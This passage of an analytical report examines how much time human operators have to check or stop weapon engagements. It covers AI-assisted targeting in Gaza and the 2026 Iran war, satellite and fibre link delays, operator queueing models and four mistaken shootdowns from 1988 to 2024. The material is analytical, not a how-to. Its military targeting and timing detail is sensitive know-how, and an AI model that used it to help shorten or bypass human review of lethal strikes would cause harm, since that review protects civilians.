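Extra time and extra information do not guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes (2025)*, participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations (2026)* found that explanations written by a large language model made people rely on its predictions more, largely when the predictions were wrong, and did not improve accuracy. The explanations appeared word by word, and the study started timing only once the whole explanation was visible. For a weapon operator, an explanation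 that takes six seconds to appear would use up six seconds of the intervention window.

### Reviewing targets that a machine has selected

In the examples so far, the targets are moving, and their motion limits the time a person has to decide. When software produces lists of people or buildings to attack, the organisation may set the deadline instead. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls this an induced scarcity of time. Its example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza, as the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported it in 2023 and 2024.

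According to those reports, automation raised the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. One anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each person that a system called Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The system's reported error rate was about 10%. Another account describes pressure from superiors, who judged staff by the number of targets they produced.

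In April 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim about seconds per target is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure comes from one person's contested account of what was normal and is not a measured review time.

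If the account is accurate, though, the content of the check would be a bigger problem than its length. Checking that a target is male cannot reveal that the system has picked the wrong man, however long the reviewer looks. If 10% of the names on a list are wrong, a reviewer who does only this check will approve nearly all of the wrongly identified men as targets. To catch these errors, the reviewer would have to go back to the evidence for each identification, and how long that takes would depend on how much evidence there is and how easily the reviewer can open it.

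Short reviews of this kind often result from staffing decisions. For example, if one reviewer had to check 100 targets in an eight-hour shift without breaks, each target would get just under five minutes. A second reviewer would raise that to nearly ten. An organisation that wants longer reviews can hire more reviewers or approve fewer targets, but neither would give a ship's crew more time to respond to a missile 26 seconds away.

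Much less is known about how targets were reviewed in the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, describe extensive American use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data and helps identify targets. It reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require at least five seconds for human decisions, cites press reports that Maven included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. ARI also refers to targeting errors and to a letter of 11 March 2026 in which senators asked the defence secretary about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties.

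These accounts support the claim that AI sped up the targeting process as a whole, but they do not establish how long anyone spent reviewing a target or that an AI recommendation caused a particular mistaken strike. A process can become faster because data arrives sooner, with human review unchanged, or because people check less. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts can assess the recommendations properly. To find out, an investigator would need records of when each reviewer opened and approved a target and what evidence they looked at.

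### How to state a decision latency

A specification that gives decision latency as "20 seconds" is incomplete because it omits how much decision times vary. In the airfield example, the other four intervals take 23 of the 50 seconds available for permission, which leaves 27 for the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that trials give a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 12, and that the times follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution is a common choice for response times because it has a long tail of slow ones. About one decision in five then takes longer than 27 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of decisions are complete, is about 43 seconds, and the 99th is about 62.

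The percentile to use depends on how many late decisions the system's owner is prepared to accept, and it means something only for a particular task in particular conditions. A usable statement for the airfield might read as follows, again with illustrative figures:

> A qualified operator is alone at the console in the third hour of a night watch, with 15 tracks on the display and no warning of a test. The operator decides whether an unidentified descending aircraft is hostile and gives the order to fire or hold fire. In 99% of trials, the operator gives the order within 27 seconds of the first relevant change on the display. At most 1% of orders are wrong.

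The error limit is necessary because an operator who approves everything immediately would meet any time limit. Trials in which the operator never responds have to count as late, because leaving them out, as the driving averages do, would hide the worst outcome. The workload should include the other tracks that compete for the operator's attention, but not the wait for a busy superior, which is command delay.

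The figure also applies only to the version of the equipment tested. After a software update that adds an AI recommendation or moves a warning on the screen, operators may notice information sooner, check it less or take longer to read it, so they have to repeat the trials. In the illustrative case above, a 99th percentile of 62 seconds is more than twice the limit. Telling operators to decide faster would probably replace late decisions with wrong ones, so the designers would need to find a way to detect the aircraft earlier, shorten another interval or give the operator an easier question.

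## Counting communication and command delay

Sensors, computers and communication links add delay before and after an operator's decision, as does any approval the operator has to get from other people. A link typically adds between a few milliseconds and a couple of seconds, while waiting for a busy colleague can add minutes.

### Where a link loses time

Propagation delay is the time a signal takes to cover the distance. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second, and only a shorter route can reduce this delay. A geostationary satellite stays above one spot on the equator at a height of 35,786 km. If the satellite is directly overhead, a signal covers about 71,600 km going up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds. The picture needs one such trip to reach the operator and the order needs another, so seeing and replying takes at least 0.48 seconds. The minimum rises to about 0.56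 seconds if the satellite is near the horizon for both the drone and the ground station.

The rest of the delay comes from processing in equipment such as sensors, encryption devices and screens. MacKenzie and Ware (1993), in *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems*, point out that a computer that draws ten frames a second and shows each one only when it is complete adds at least a tenth of a second. Video encoding reduces the video data to fit the link, partly by comparing successive frames. An encoder that holds back three frames at 30 frames a second adds another tenth of a second.

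Network scheduling delay is the wait for a turn on a shared link, and it grows with traffic. Retransmission adds delay when part of a message arrives damaged and the receiver asks for it again. Over a geostationary satellite, the original transmission, the request and the repeat each take 0.24 seconds, so a part that has to be sent twice arrives intact after at least 0.72 seconds. A test on a lightly used, error-free link misses both delays.

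Engineers can measure the whole display delay by putting a running clock in front of the camera and photographing the clock and its image on the operator's screen together. The difference between the two readings is the delay. To measure the command delay, they need synchronised records of when the operator pressed the control and when the weapon received the command.

Reported delays vary widely. Thirtyacre (2022), in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, cites a 2005 Dutch report that gives a typical range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way when crews fly aircraft by satellite. The lower figure is barely above the minimum signal travel time and leaves almost no time for encoding or processing, so a buyer who sees it on a data sheet should ask whether it covers only propagation. The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology describes video with 0.4 seconds of latency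 as "almost real time".

Shorter signal routes greatly reduce delay. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a crew at the local base flies the Predator and Reaper drones during take-off and landing over a direct radio link, which reaches about 170 miles (270 km). A crew in the United States takes over by satellite for the rest of the flight. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, has also flown one over a low-orbit satellite link, which the company claims "significantly reduces latency", according to Seapower's *GA-ASI Flight Tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A*.

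| Link | Ground-to-ground path | Propagation each way | Reported delay each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio at full range | 270 km | 0.001 s | |
| Satellite at 550 km (illustrative), overhead | 1,100 km | 0.004 s | "Significantly" reduced, in the maker's words |
| Geostationary satellite, overhead | 71,600 km | 0.24 s | 0.25–1.0 s, in Thirtyacre |

A signal sent through low-orbit satellites may pass between several of them and then cross a ground network. Another 10,000 km through space adds only about 0.03 seconds, so the equipment probably causes most of the delay on such links.

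### Acting on an old picture

A remote operator sees where things were a moment ago, and the operator's command arrives after they have moved again. Suppose, for illustration, that the display lags by 0.8 seconds and a command takes 0.4 seconds to arrive. Even if the operator decides instantly, in those 1.2 seconds a person on foot moves about 2 metres, a car at 20 metres per second moves 24 metres, and an airliner at 250 metres per second moves 300 metres.

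The loitering munition described earlier, diving at 50 metres per second, has to start turning about 1.2 seconds before impact to miss its target by 20 metres. If the total link delay is 1.2 seconds and the operator reacts in one second, which is fast, a passer-by has to come into the camera's view at least 3.4 seconds before impact for the operator to abort in time. The munition is then still 170 metres away. With a total link delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is 2.4 seconds, or 120 metres.

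Link delay matters much less when decisions are slower. An operator who takes 20 seconds to judge whether a track is hostile gains little from saving one second on a satellite link. The money for a faster link might be better spent on earlier detection or a second operator.

The display should also show the operator how old the picture is, because frozen video of an empty street looks just like live video of one.

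### Controlling a machine through a delay

In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) inserted a delay between an operator's controls and a mechanical manipulator. Most operators spontaneously adopted a strategy he called "move and wait", in which they made a movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one. Ferrell could use measurements made without a delay to predict accurately how long a task would take with one. As a rough illustration, a task that takes ten seconds without a delay would take almost twenty if the operator had to wait eight times for 1.2 seconds each.

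Move-and-wait is safe when the object stays where it is. Even then, short delays can cost more time than their length suggests. MacKenzie and Ware asked eight people to move a mouse cursor onto targets of various sizes and distances. When the researchers raised the lag from 0.008 to 0.225 seconds, the average movement time went from 0.91 to 1.49 seconds and the error rate from 3.6% to 11.3%. The extra time was more than twice the extra lag, which fits the idea that people home in on a target through several corrections and pay for the lag at each one. The researchers summarised their results in a formula, with times in milliseconds:

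**movement time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty**

Difficulty is log₂(distance to the target ÷ its width + 1). At a difficulty of 7, where the target is about 127 times as far away as it is wide, a half-second lag raises the predicted time from 1.4 to 4.9 seconds. (The paper prints 5.9, but its formula gives 4.9.) The prediction is rough because that lag is more than double the longest one tested, but an operator who has to hit a small abort button with a lagging cursor could be delayed by several times the lag.

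Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with round-trip delays of up to 1.25 seconds, and scored their final positions from −1 (directly in front of the enemy) to +1 (directly behind). A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and by 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary tests with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots often flew into the ground.

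These thresholds are hard to meet by satellite. The minimum geostationary delay of 0.48 seconds is almost double the delay that did no harm, and a link with one second of delay each way is well past the point where pilots lost control. Thirtyacre deliberately gave the pilots a better aircraft than their opponent's, which is one reason many kept an advantage even at 1.25 seconds. In an even match, he expects that the same loss would put the delayed pilot in a position from which they would probably lose the fight.

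He also noticed that the pilots got stuck correcting their own manoeuvres and only occasionally went back to observing, which he likens to a dynamic form of move-and-wait. If weapon operators do the same, delay could make them less likely to notice they have the wrong target. The experiment did not test this because its pilots always had the correct target.

*Investigating the Impact of Communication Delays and Bandwidth Restrictions on Remote Operations* (Bauer, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports similar limits under water. An experienced operator steered a small underwater vehicle around a target while the researchers added delay to the link. The vehicle stayed controllable with up to about 0.1 seconds of added delay. Precise work became impossible from 0.5 seconds, and above one second the operator could barely control the vehicle. The researchers call these results preliminary and subjective.

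Their test of a lower-bandwidth link is at least as relevant to stopping an attack. Below about 15 megabits per second, the video broke down while commands still got through. An operator could then send an abort order but could not see whether one was needed, and the system would still pass a link test that checked only whether commands arrived.

The delay an operator can tolerate depends on the vehicle and the task, so each design needs its own tests. Milliman, in *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*, describes how US Navy engineers crashed hundreds of simulated Pioneer and Predator drones to find the delays at which operators lost control in situations such as landing.

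Designers can also have an onboard computer handle the delicate part of the task. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Demonstrates SATCOM Launch and Recovery Capability for MQ-9B* (2018) reports automatic take-offs and landings over a satellite link, which remove the need for a crew at the local base. Another option is a display that predicts where the aircraft will be when the command arrives. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that graphical overlays and prediction can partly compensate for poor and delayed images. Prediction works best for the operator's own aircraft, because the computer has a record of the commands on their way to it. It has no such information about people on the ground, so it cannot predict that a child is about to run out of a house.

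### Delay between people

When an operator has to ask someone else, it takes time to state the request, understand it and return the answer. If an operator needs 8 seconds to describe a track by voice and the listener needs 4 seconds to repeat it back, each call takes 12 seconds. A request that passes through one intermediate officer needs two such calls, or 24 seconds. Two five-second calls bring the answer back, for a total of 34 seconds, not counting time to think. That is nearly three times the 12 seconds of command delay in the airfield example. (All these figures are illustrative.) A shared display can remove most of the description, because the superior already sees the track. The superior's thinking time still counts as command delay, since the request remains pending until the answer comes.

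The person asked may also need to consult others. *Army Tactical Missile System and Fixed-Wing*, a thesis on attacking urgent targets, divides the process into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The "target" phase alone includes checks on range, accuracy, threat, risk and deconfliction, which means keeping friendly forces out of the weapon's way. If three specialists need 40, 60 and 90 seconds for their checks (again illustrative), they take 190 seconds one after another but only 90 if they start together. When they start together, speeding up the two shorter checks does not reduce the total time.

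There is time for legal review of a strike that planners prepare hours in advance, but not in the 26 seconds that a ship may have against a fast missile. In that case, lawyers have to work beforehand on the rules for when the crew may fire, and the crew has to judge whether the track meets those rules. A system that depends on a lawyer's approval during an engagement needs a measurement of how long that approval takes, including the time to find the lawyer at night.

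Late requests may also be less likely to succeed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built this into a simulator in which one person supervised four armed drones. Operators could ask higher authority to move the time of an attack. An answer always took five seconds, and operators could not make another such request while they waited. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made just before the deadline had no chance. Cummings and Mitchell chose these values rather than measuring them in a real headquarters, but they considered the pattern realistic.

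### Waiting for a busy operator

People can solve only one complex problem at a time, as Cummings and Mitchell note, so cases that arrive close together form a queue. The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random, that the times needed to handle them follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that one operator takes them in order. If the operator can finish *m* cases a minute on average and *a* cases arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, in minutes, is:

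**average time per case = 1 ÷ (*m* − *a*)**

An operator who needs an average of 20 seconds per case can finish three a minute (all figures in this example are illustrative). If two cases arrive each minute, a case takes one minute on average, including 40 seconds of waiting, and 37% of cases take more than a minute. If 2.7 arrive each minute, the average rises to 3.3 minutes, because the operator works at the same speed but has only 10% of the time free to clear any backlog. If three or more arrive each minute, the average wait keeps growing.

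Communication and command delay severely reduces the time available before a deadline. If the airfield operator is allowed to act without asking a superior, 39 seconds of the 50-second window are left for waiting and deciding.

| Arrivals per minute | Operator busy | Average time per case | Cases that miss 39 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated case | | 20 s | 14% |
| 1 | 33% | 30 s | 27% |
| 2 | 67% | 60 s | 52% |
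| 2.7 | 90% | 200 s | 82% |

At 2.7 cases a minute, adding a second operator who shares the queue cuts the average delay from 200 seconds to about 25, because a case now waits only when both operators are busy. Taking urgent cases first also helps, if someone can tell which ones are urgent without examining them all.

Real attacks are harder on operators than those in this model because they tend to arrive in bursts. If ten objects appear together and each takes 20 seconds, the last one waits three minutes, even if the rest of the night is quiet. The average arrival rate over a shift would not show this delay.

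Operators also lose time when they don't notice that a case is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell start from a formula for how many vehicles one person can manage, which divides the time a vehicle can be left alone by the time it needs attention, and adds one. If a drone can be left for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention (illustrative figures), one person can manage four. If each drone also waits 60 seconds for the operator to notice it and become free, one person can manage only two. In their simulation, including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and failure to notice was the main cause. Even when the drones acted unless the operator vetoed them, the cut was 36%. They also cite studies where performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, which the operator in the example reaches at just over two cases a minute.

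The best-known capacity figure for missiles comes from an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated Tomahawks in flight to urgent targets. They supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time while doing other tasks. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that operators could handle up to 12, but that their performance and situational awareness became much worse with 16. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so operators only had to decide where each should go. The limit of 12 therefore applies to assigning missiles to targets, and would probably be lower if operators also had to check whether each target was the right one.

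The same review gives an estimate of five combat drones per operator for missions against air defences. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones but could manage the missions of no more than three. Anyone who claims that one person can "control" 15 weapons therefore needs to describe what that person does for each.

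Software can add targets to a queue faster than any sensor crew can. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* (2026) reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI system that searches drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. At an illustrative one minute each, validation would take 200 hours. Since a week has only 168 hours, one reviewer working around the clock would fall behind.

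### How jamming moves the last human decision

Jamming can make a short link delay indefinite. In Ukraine, one response has been to replace the radio on some attack drones with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them. The fibre carries the picture and the commands as light, so radio jamming does not affect them. A signal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel through 20 km of fibre. The operator can watch and steer until impact unless the fibre breaks, but the drone has to carry the spool and can fly no further than the fibre reaches.

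The other approach automates the last part of the flight, so that a drone whose link fails can still reach the target its operator picked. In the earlier example of such a drone, nobody could intervene for the last 20 seconds. The designers of the override path have to decide whether the drone should attack at all after losing its link.

An operator with a working fibre link can still react to a civilian who appears five seconds before impact, but would never see that civilian during an automated approach with no link. Both designs can look equally "human in the loop" on paper.

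The evidence on how much human control remains is patchy. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, fully autonomous weapons are still rare. Most systems keep an operator who approves or supervises attacks, and use autonomy to get through jamming, avoid collisions or guide the drone over the last stretch. Armed ground robots that held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025 were remotely controlled. The article relies partly on statements by Ukrainian officials and gives no figures for how often drones finish an attack without a communication link.

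It also describes an exception, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone, which was designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. The queueing example supports the claim that waiting can lead to deaths, since an operator with ten simultaneous cases will miss most short deadlines. Whether the interceptor saves lives overall also depends on how often it picks the wrong object and what else is flying in the area.

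Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants drone operators off the battlefield, and in the near term the country aims to let them fly drones from anywhere on its territory. The distance would add little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 km of fibre in about 0.005 seconds. The drone would still need a link over the last few kilometres at the front, where jamming is most likely to cut it.

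## How time was spent in four mistaken shootdowns

In four mistaken shootdowns between 1988 and 2024, investigators can compare the time the crews had with how they used it. The crews may have had so little time that nobody could have recognised the aircraft, even with accurate displays. Alternatively, they may have had enough time but relied on wrong information, or followed a procedure that did not make them check it. The difference matters to designers because earlier detection and faster links do little to help a crew that trusts a faulty identification system.

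One way to test the explanations is to ask whether the crew would have held fire if they had had another minute with the same information, or correct information with no extra time.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 local time Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. At 10:24 the cruiser launched two Standard Missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

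Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. Navy's investigation, found that the crew's testimony did not match the ship's recorded data. An operator had reported a transponder code that suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter, although the airliner was transmitting a civilian code. Shortly before the launch, people in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew fights, reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the recordings show that it was climbing.

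According to Fogarty's report, the captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning that the track might be a threat and deciding to fire. He told his superior headquarters what he intended to do, and it agreed, so command delay did not prevent anyone from stopping the attack. The ship also broadcast warnings, but the airliner could not receive those sent on a military frequency, and its pilots did not answer the others.

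Fogarty considered the shortage of time a significant factor. The gunboats took up much of the captain's attention and left him little opportunity to check what his team told him. But the most useful check, comparing two altitude readings a few seconds apart, was quick and would have shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The room's large displays did not show altitude, so someone had to call it up on a smaller screen and remember the previous reading.

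Some people reached the right answer in the time available. An officer on the Vincennes called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate monitoring the same track, judged that it was not a threat.

Another three minutes might have helped if someone had used them to recheck the altitude. If everyone had kept repeating the same reports, the captain would only have seen what he took for a fighter come closer. A correct altitude report would have removed one of his main reasons for firing, even with no extra time. Wrong information therefore explains more of this case than lack of time does, although the gunfight made the error harder to catch.

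### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmitters, and the aircraft seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence.

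Some accounts put the crew's decision time at less than ten seconds, but the British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, put it at about one minute. The shorter figure is wrong for the decision as a whole, though it could be right for part of the sequence, such as the interval between a last check and the launch.

The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would then probably have reclassified it. So the crew had time they did not use. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the board listed the training and the firing doctrine among the contributory factors.

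Crews understandably learn to fire early. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. How often Iraq was likely to fire such a missile therefore mattered a great deal. The board found that the computer's classification criteria were too broad because they covered weapons worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq.

Poor communications added to the problem. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring one. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. A missing IFF reply proves very little by itself, since neither an enemy aircraft nor a friendly one with a broken transponder would reply.

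On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the crew brought their launchers to a ready state while the system was in an automatic mode, and the system then fired without a separate order. If so, more time to assess the target would not have been enough, because the crew also needed to know that readying the launchers in that mode would fire the missiles.

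### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The Boeing 737 had taken off minutes earlier.

Three days later Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile 19 km away. He said the operator needed approval to fire but could not reach his command, and had ten seconds to decide.

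The speed of a cruise missile does not explain a ten-second deadline. At 250 metres per second (an illustrative speed), a missile takes 76 seconds to cover 19 km. Allowing for a safe interception distance and the interceptor's flight time still leaves most of a minute. The ten seconds may be the time left after the failed call, or how long the operator felt he had.

Iran's official accident report (2021) describes a longer sequence. The crew had moved their launcher and had not realigned it properly, so the directions on their display were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be coming from a different direction. The operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, he fired without an answer, which the procedures did not allow. He fired a second missile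 about half a minute later.

In the timing condition, a call that never gets through counts as a command delay with no upper limit. Under a permission arrangement, the operator should have held fire when he got no answer. He took the silence to mean the decision was his, so in practice he went from needing permission to acting independently as soon as the link failed.

The best chance to prevent the shootdown came hours earlier, when the authorities could have stopped civilian flights. A Canadian government forensic team (2021) criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open and concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own. Both the ten-second figure and the longer timeline come from Iran, whose forces fired, and Canada considers its explanation incomplete.

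### What USS Gettysburg's crew did not know

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Both crew members of the destroyed jet ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation report in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. According to Air Force Times, the report describes an entirely avoidable incident.

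The cruiser was responsible for the air defence of the carrier's strike group, but The War Zone reports that it had operated with the other ships on only seven of the previous 45 days. The crew took no part in planning that day's attack on Houthi targets in Yemen. The air wing's air defence briefing for the operation did not reach every unit, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it.

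Two systems that should have shown the crew which aircraft were friendly, IFF and Link 16, had been failing for weeks. Operators said that old IFF data stayed on the screen and that the system did not match IFF replies with the right tracks. Link 16, a data network through which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and report their own positions, worked badly and often dropped out, including for about three hours that evening.

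Both faults count as display delay in the timing condition. If a friendly aircraft's reply never reaches the screen, the delay never ends, and the crew cannot make up for it by deciding faster. An operator who knows about the fault can at least look for other evidence. However, the Washington Times reports that the watch had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators were unaware of the IFF malfunction.

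The Houthis also responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice his concern. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. People on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew's displays labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown".

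| Time on 21 December (11:25 p.m. is in UTC) | Event, as Air Force Times reports it |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Strike aircraft take off |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 is down |
| 11:25–11:26 p.m. | The cruiser fires two SM-2 missiles at two Super Hornets |
| 11:25 p.m. | A lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly symbols on a supposed missile track |
| Soon afterwards | "Stop shooting at us" comes over a voice circuit |
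| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The staff's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The crew had reason to expect missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official as saying that the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. A jet returning to a carrier also descends towards the ships, as an incoming missile may, although a jet preparing to land is normally much slower. According to The Washington Times, investigators found "multiple data points" from which the operators should have known the aircraft were friendly.

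The public accounts do not establish how many seconds passed between when the first jet appeared to be a threat and the launch. That interval may have been short, because the ship had just restored its full radar coverage. Most of the chances to prevent the error came earlier, in the hours before the shooting, when someone could have told the new watch that IFF was unreliable, checked by radio which aircraft were still in the air, or passed on the plan for their return.

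Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This is the strongest evidence that the crew did not run out of time. The watchstanders failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists poor cohesion across the group and too little joint training.

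Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain of the Gettysburg, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Fogarty had judged the captain of the Vincennes much less harshly and thought he had acted prudently on what he knew. But the Gettysburg investigators also found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that people up and down the chain of command relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

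### Almost five minutes without an order

On the carrier, the first sign of the mistake came at 11:25, when the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, the officer running the staff's watch, did not cancel it or direct anyone to break engage, hold fire or cease fire.

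Any of those orders could have prevented another launch if the cruiser had received and obeyed it. Only "hold fire" would also have applied to missiles already in flight. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire, but according to Air Force Times, commanders saw the disaster coming too late for the word to avert it.

The intervention window for the second jet was much shorter than the five minutes. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. If those times are rounded down to the minute, the launches were less than two minutes apart. The War Zone reports that the second jet was about a minute behind the first, and that its crew saw the first missile explode before the second one launched. Anyone who reacted to that explosion probably had a minute or less to prevent the second launch.

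Suppose, using illustrative figures, that the staff needed 3 seconds to hear the call, 10 to decide and 12 to pass the order by voice, and that the cruiser's crew needed 5 to respond. The order would have taken 30 seconds in total, so it would have arrived in time if the gap was a minute but not if it was 20 seconds. The published timeline does not give the time of the call to the second, so the call may also have come after the second launch. According to Task & Purpose, investigators nevertheless concluded that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second aircraft.

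A warning that the targets might be American was enough for him to justify a pause, although pausing would have been risky if a real missile had been on the way. The staff seem to have spent the time finding out what had happened. Air Force Times reports that word of possible friendly fire spread while nobody gave an order.

Most of the five minutes came after the second missile had passed its target, but the delay still mattered because the cruiser had targeted a third friendly aircraft. The cruiser did not fire on that aircraft, and the press accounts do not explain why.

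The War Zone also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. This is consistent with the finding about the battle watch captain if somebody else made those calls. In that case, an officer with authority gave no order, and other people's calls did not get through to those who could stop the firing.

The aircrews knew what was happening but could do little about it. The first crew watched the missile climb, assumed it was chasing a drone, and then saw it turn towards them. A source quoted by The Maritime Executive said the crew ejected about three seconds before it hit. A helicopter commander who saw the missile told investigators there had been no warning before the shot, Business Insider reports.

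### What happened to the second missile

The second crew also considered ejecting, but the pilot instead switched on the afterburners to outrun the missile, which was correcting its course towards them. He then saw its motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it, and exploded in the water. A Super Hornet is about 18 metres long, so the distance was roughly 18 to 37 metres, which agrees with an early report of "as little as 100 feet" (30 metres).

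Within days of the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times later reported that the missile deactivated, but did not explain how or at whose command. The parts of the investigation quoted in Air Force Times and The War Zone describe what the crew saw and do not mention an abort.

The crew's observations cannot establish why the missile missed. Motor burnout alone does not explain it, because a missile can usually keep steering for some time afterwards. The pilot's manoeuvre may have been enough, particularly if the missile was losing speed. The missile may also have had a fault, or someone may have aborted the engagement by cutting its guidance. An abort must have come late in the flight, because the missile was still correcting its course when the crew saw it coming.

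The battle watch captain said nothing during those minutes, so he did not order an abort. Someone else on the cruiser could have acted without waiting for him, but it remains unresolved whether anyone did. The second jet's escape is therefore not evidence that the means of stopping a missile worked.

In February 2024, according to Business Insider, a German warship targeted an American Reaper drone by mistake, and its missiles failed to reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The drone survived by luck, so a review that counted every missed shot as a successful intervention would misread the case. A review that counted only lost aircraft would leave it out.

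### Too little time, or the wrong information?

| Case | Time available | What the crew wrongly believed | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | About 3 min 40 s | A fighter was descending towards the ship | The altitude readings |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 min | A missile was heading for the battery | Waiting, or a wider picture of the airspace |
| Flight 752 | 10 s (Hajizadeh), or under a minute from detection to launch | A cruise missile was approaching | A correctly aligned launcher, or contact with the coordination centre |
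| USS Gettysburg | Not published to the second, but "sufficient" according to investigators | Anti-ship missiles were approaching and all friendly aircraft had landed | Working IFF, a proper handover, or a radio check |

In all four cases, correct information would probably have prevented the attack without any extra time. It is harder to show that extra time would have prevented the attacks without correct information. More time would have helped the Patriot crew, since the Tornado was about to change course, and might have let the Iranian operator try his command again. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, more time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the identification.

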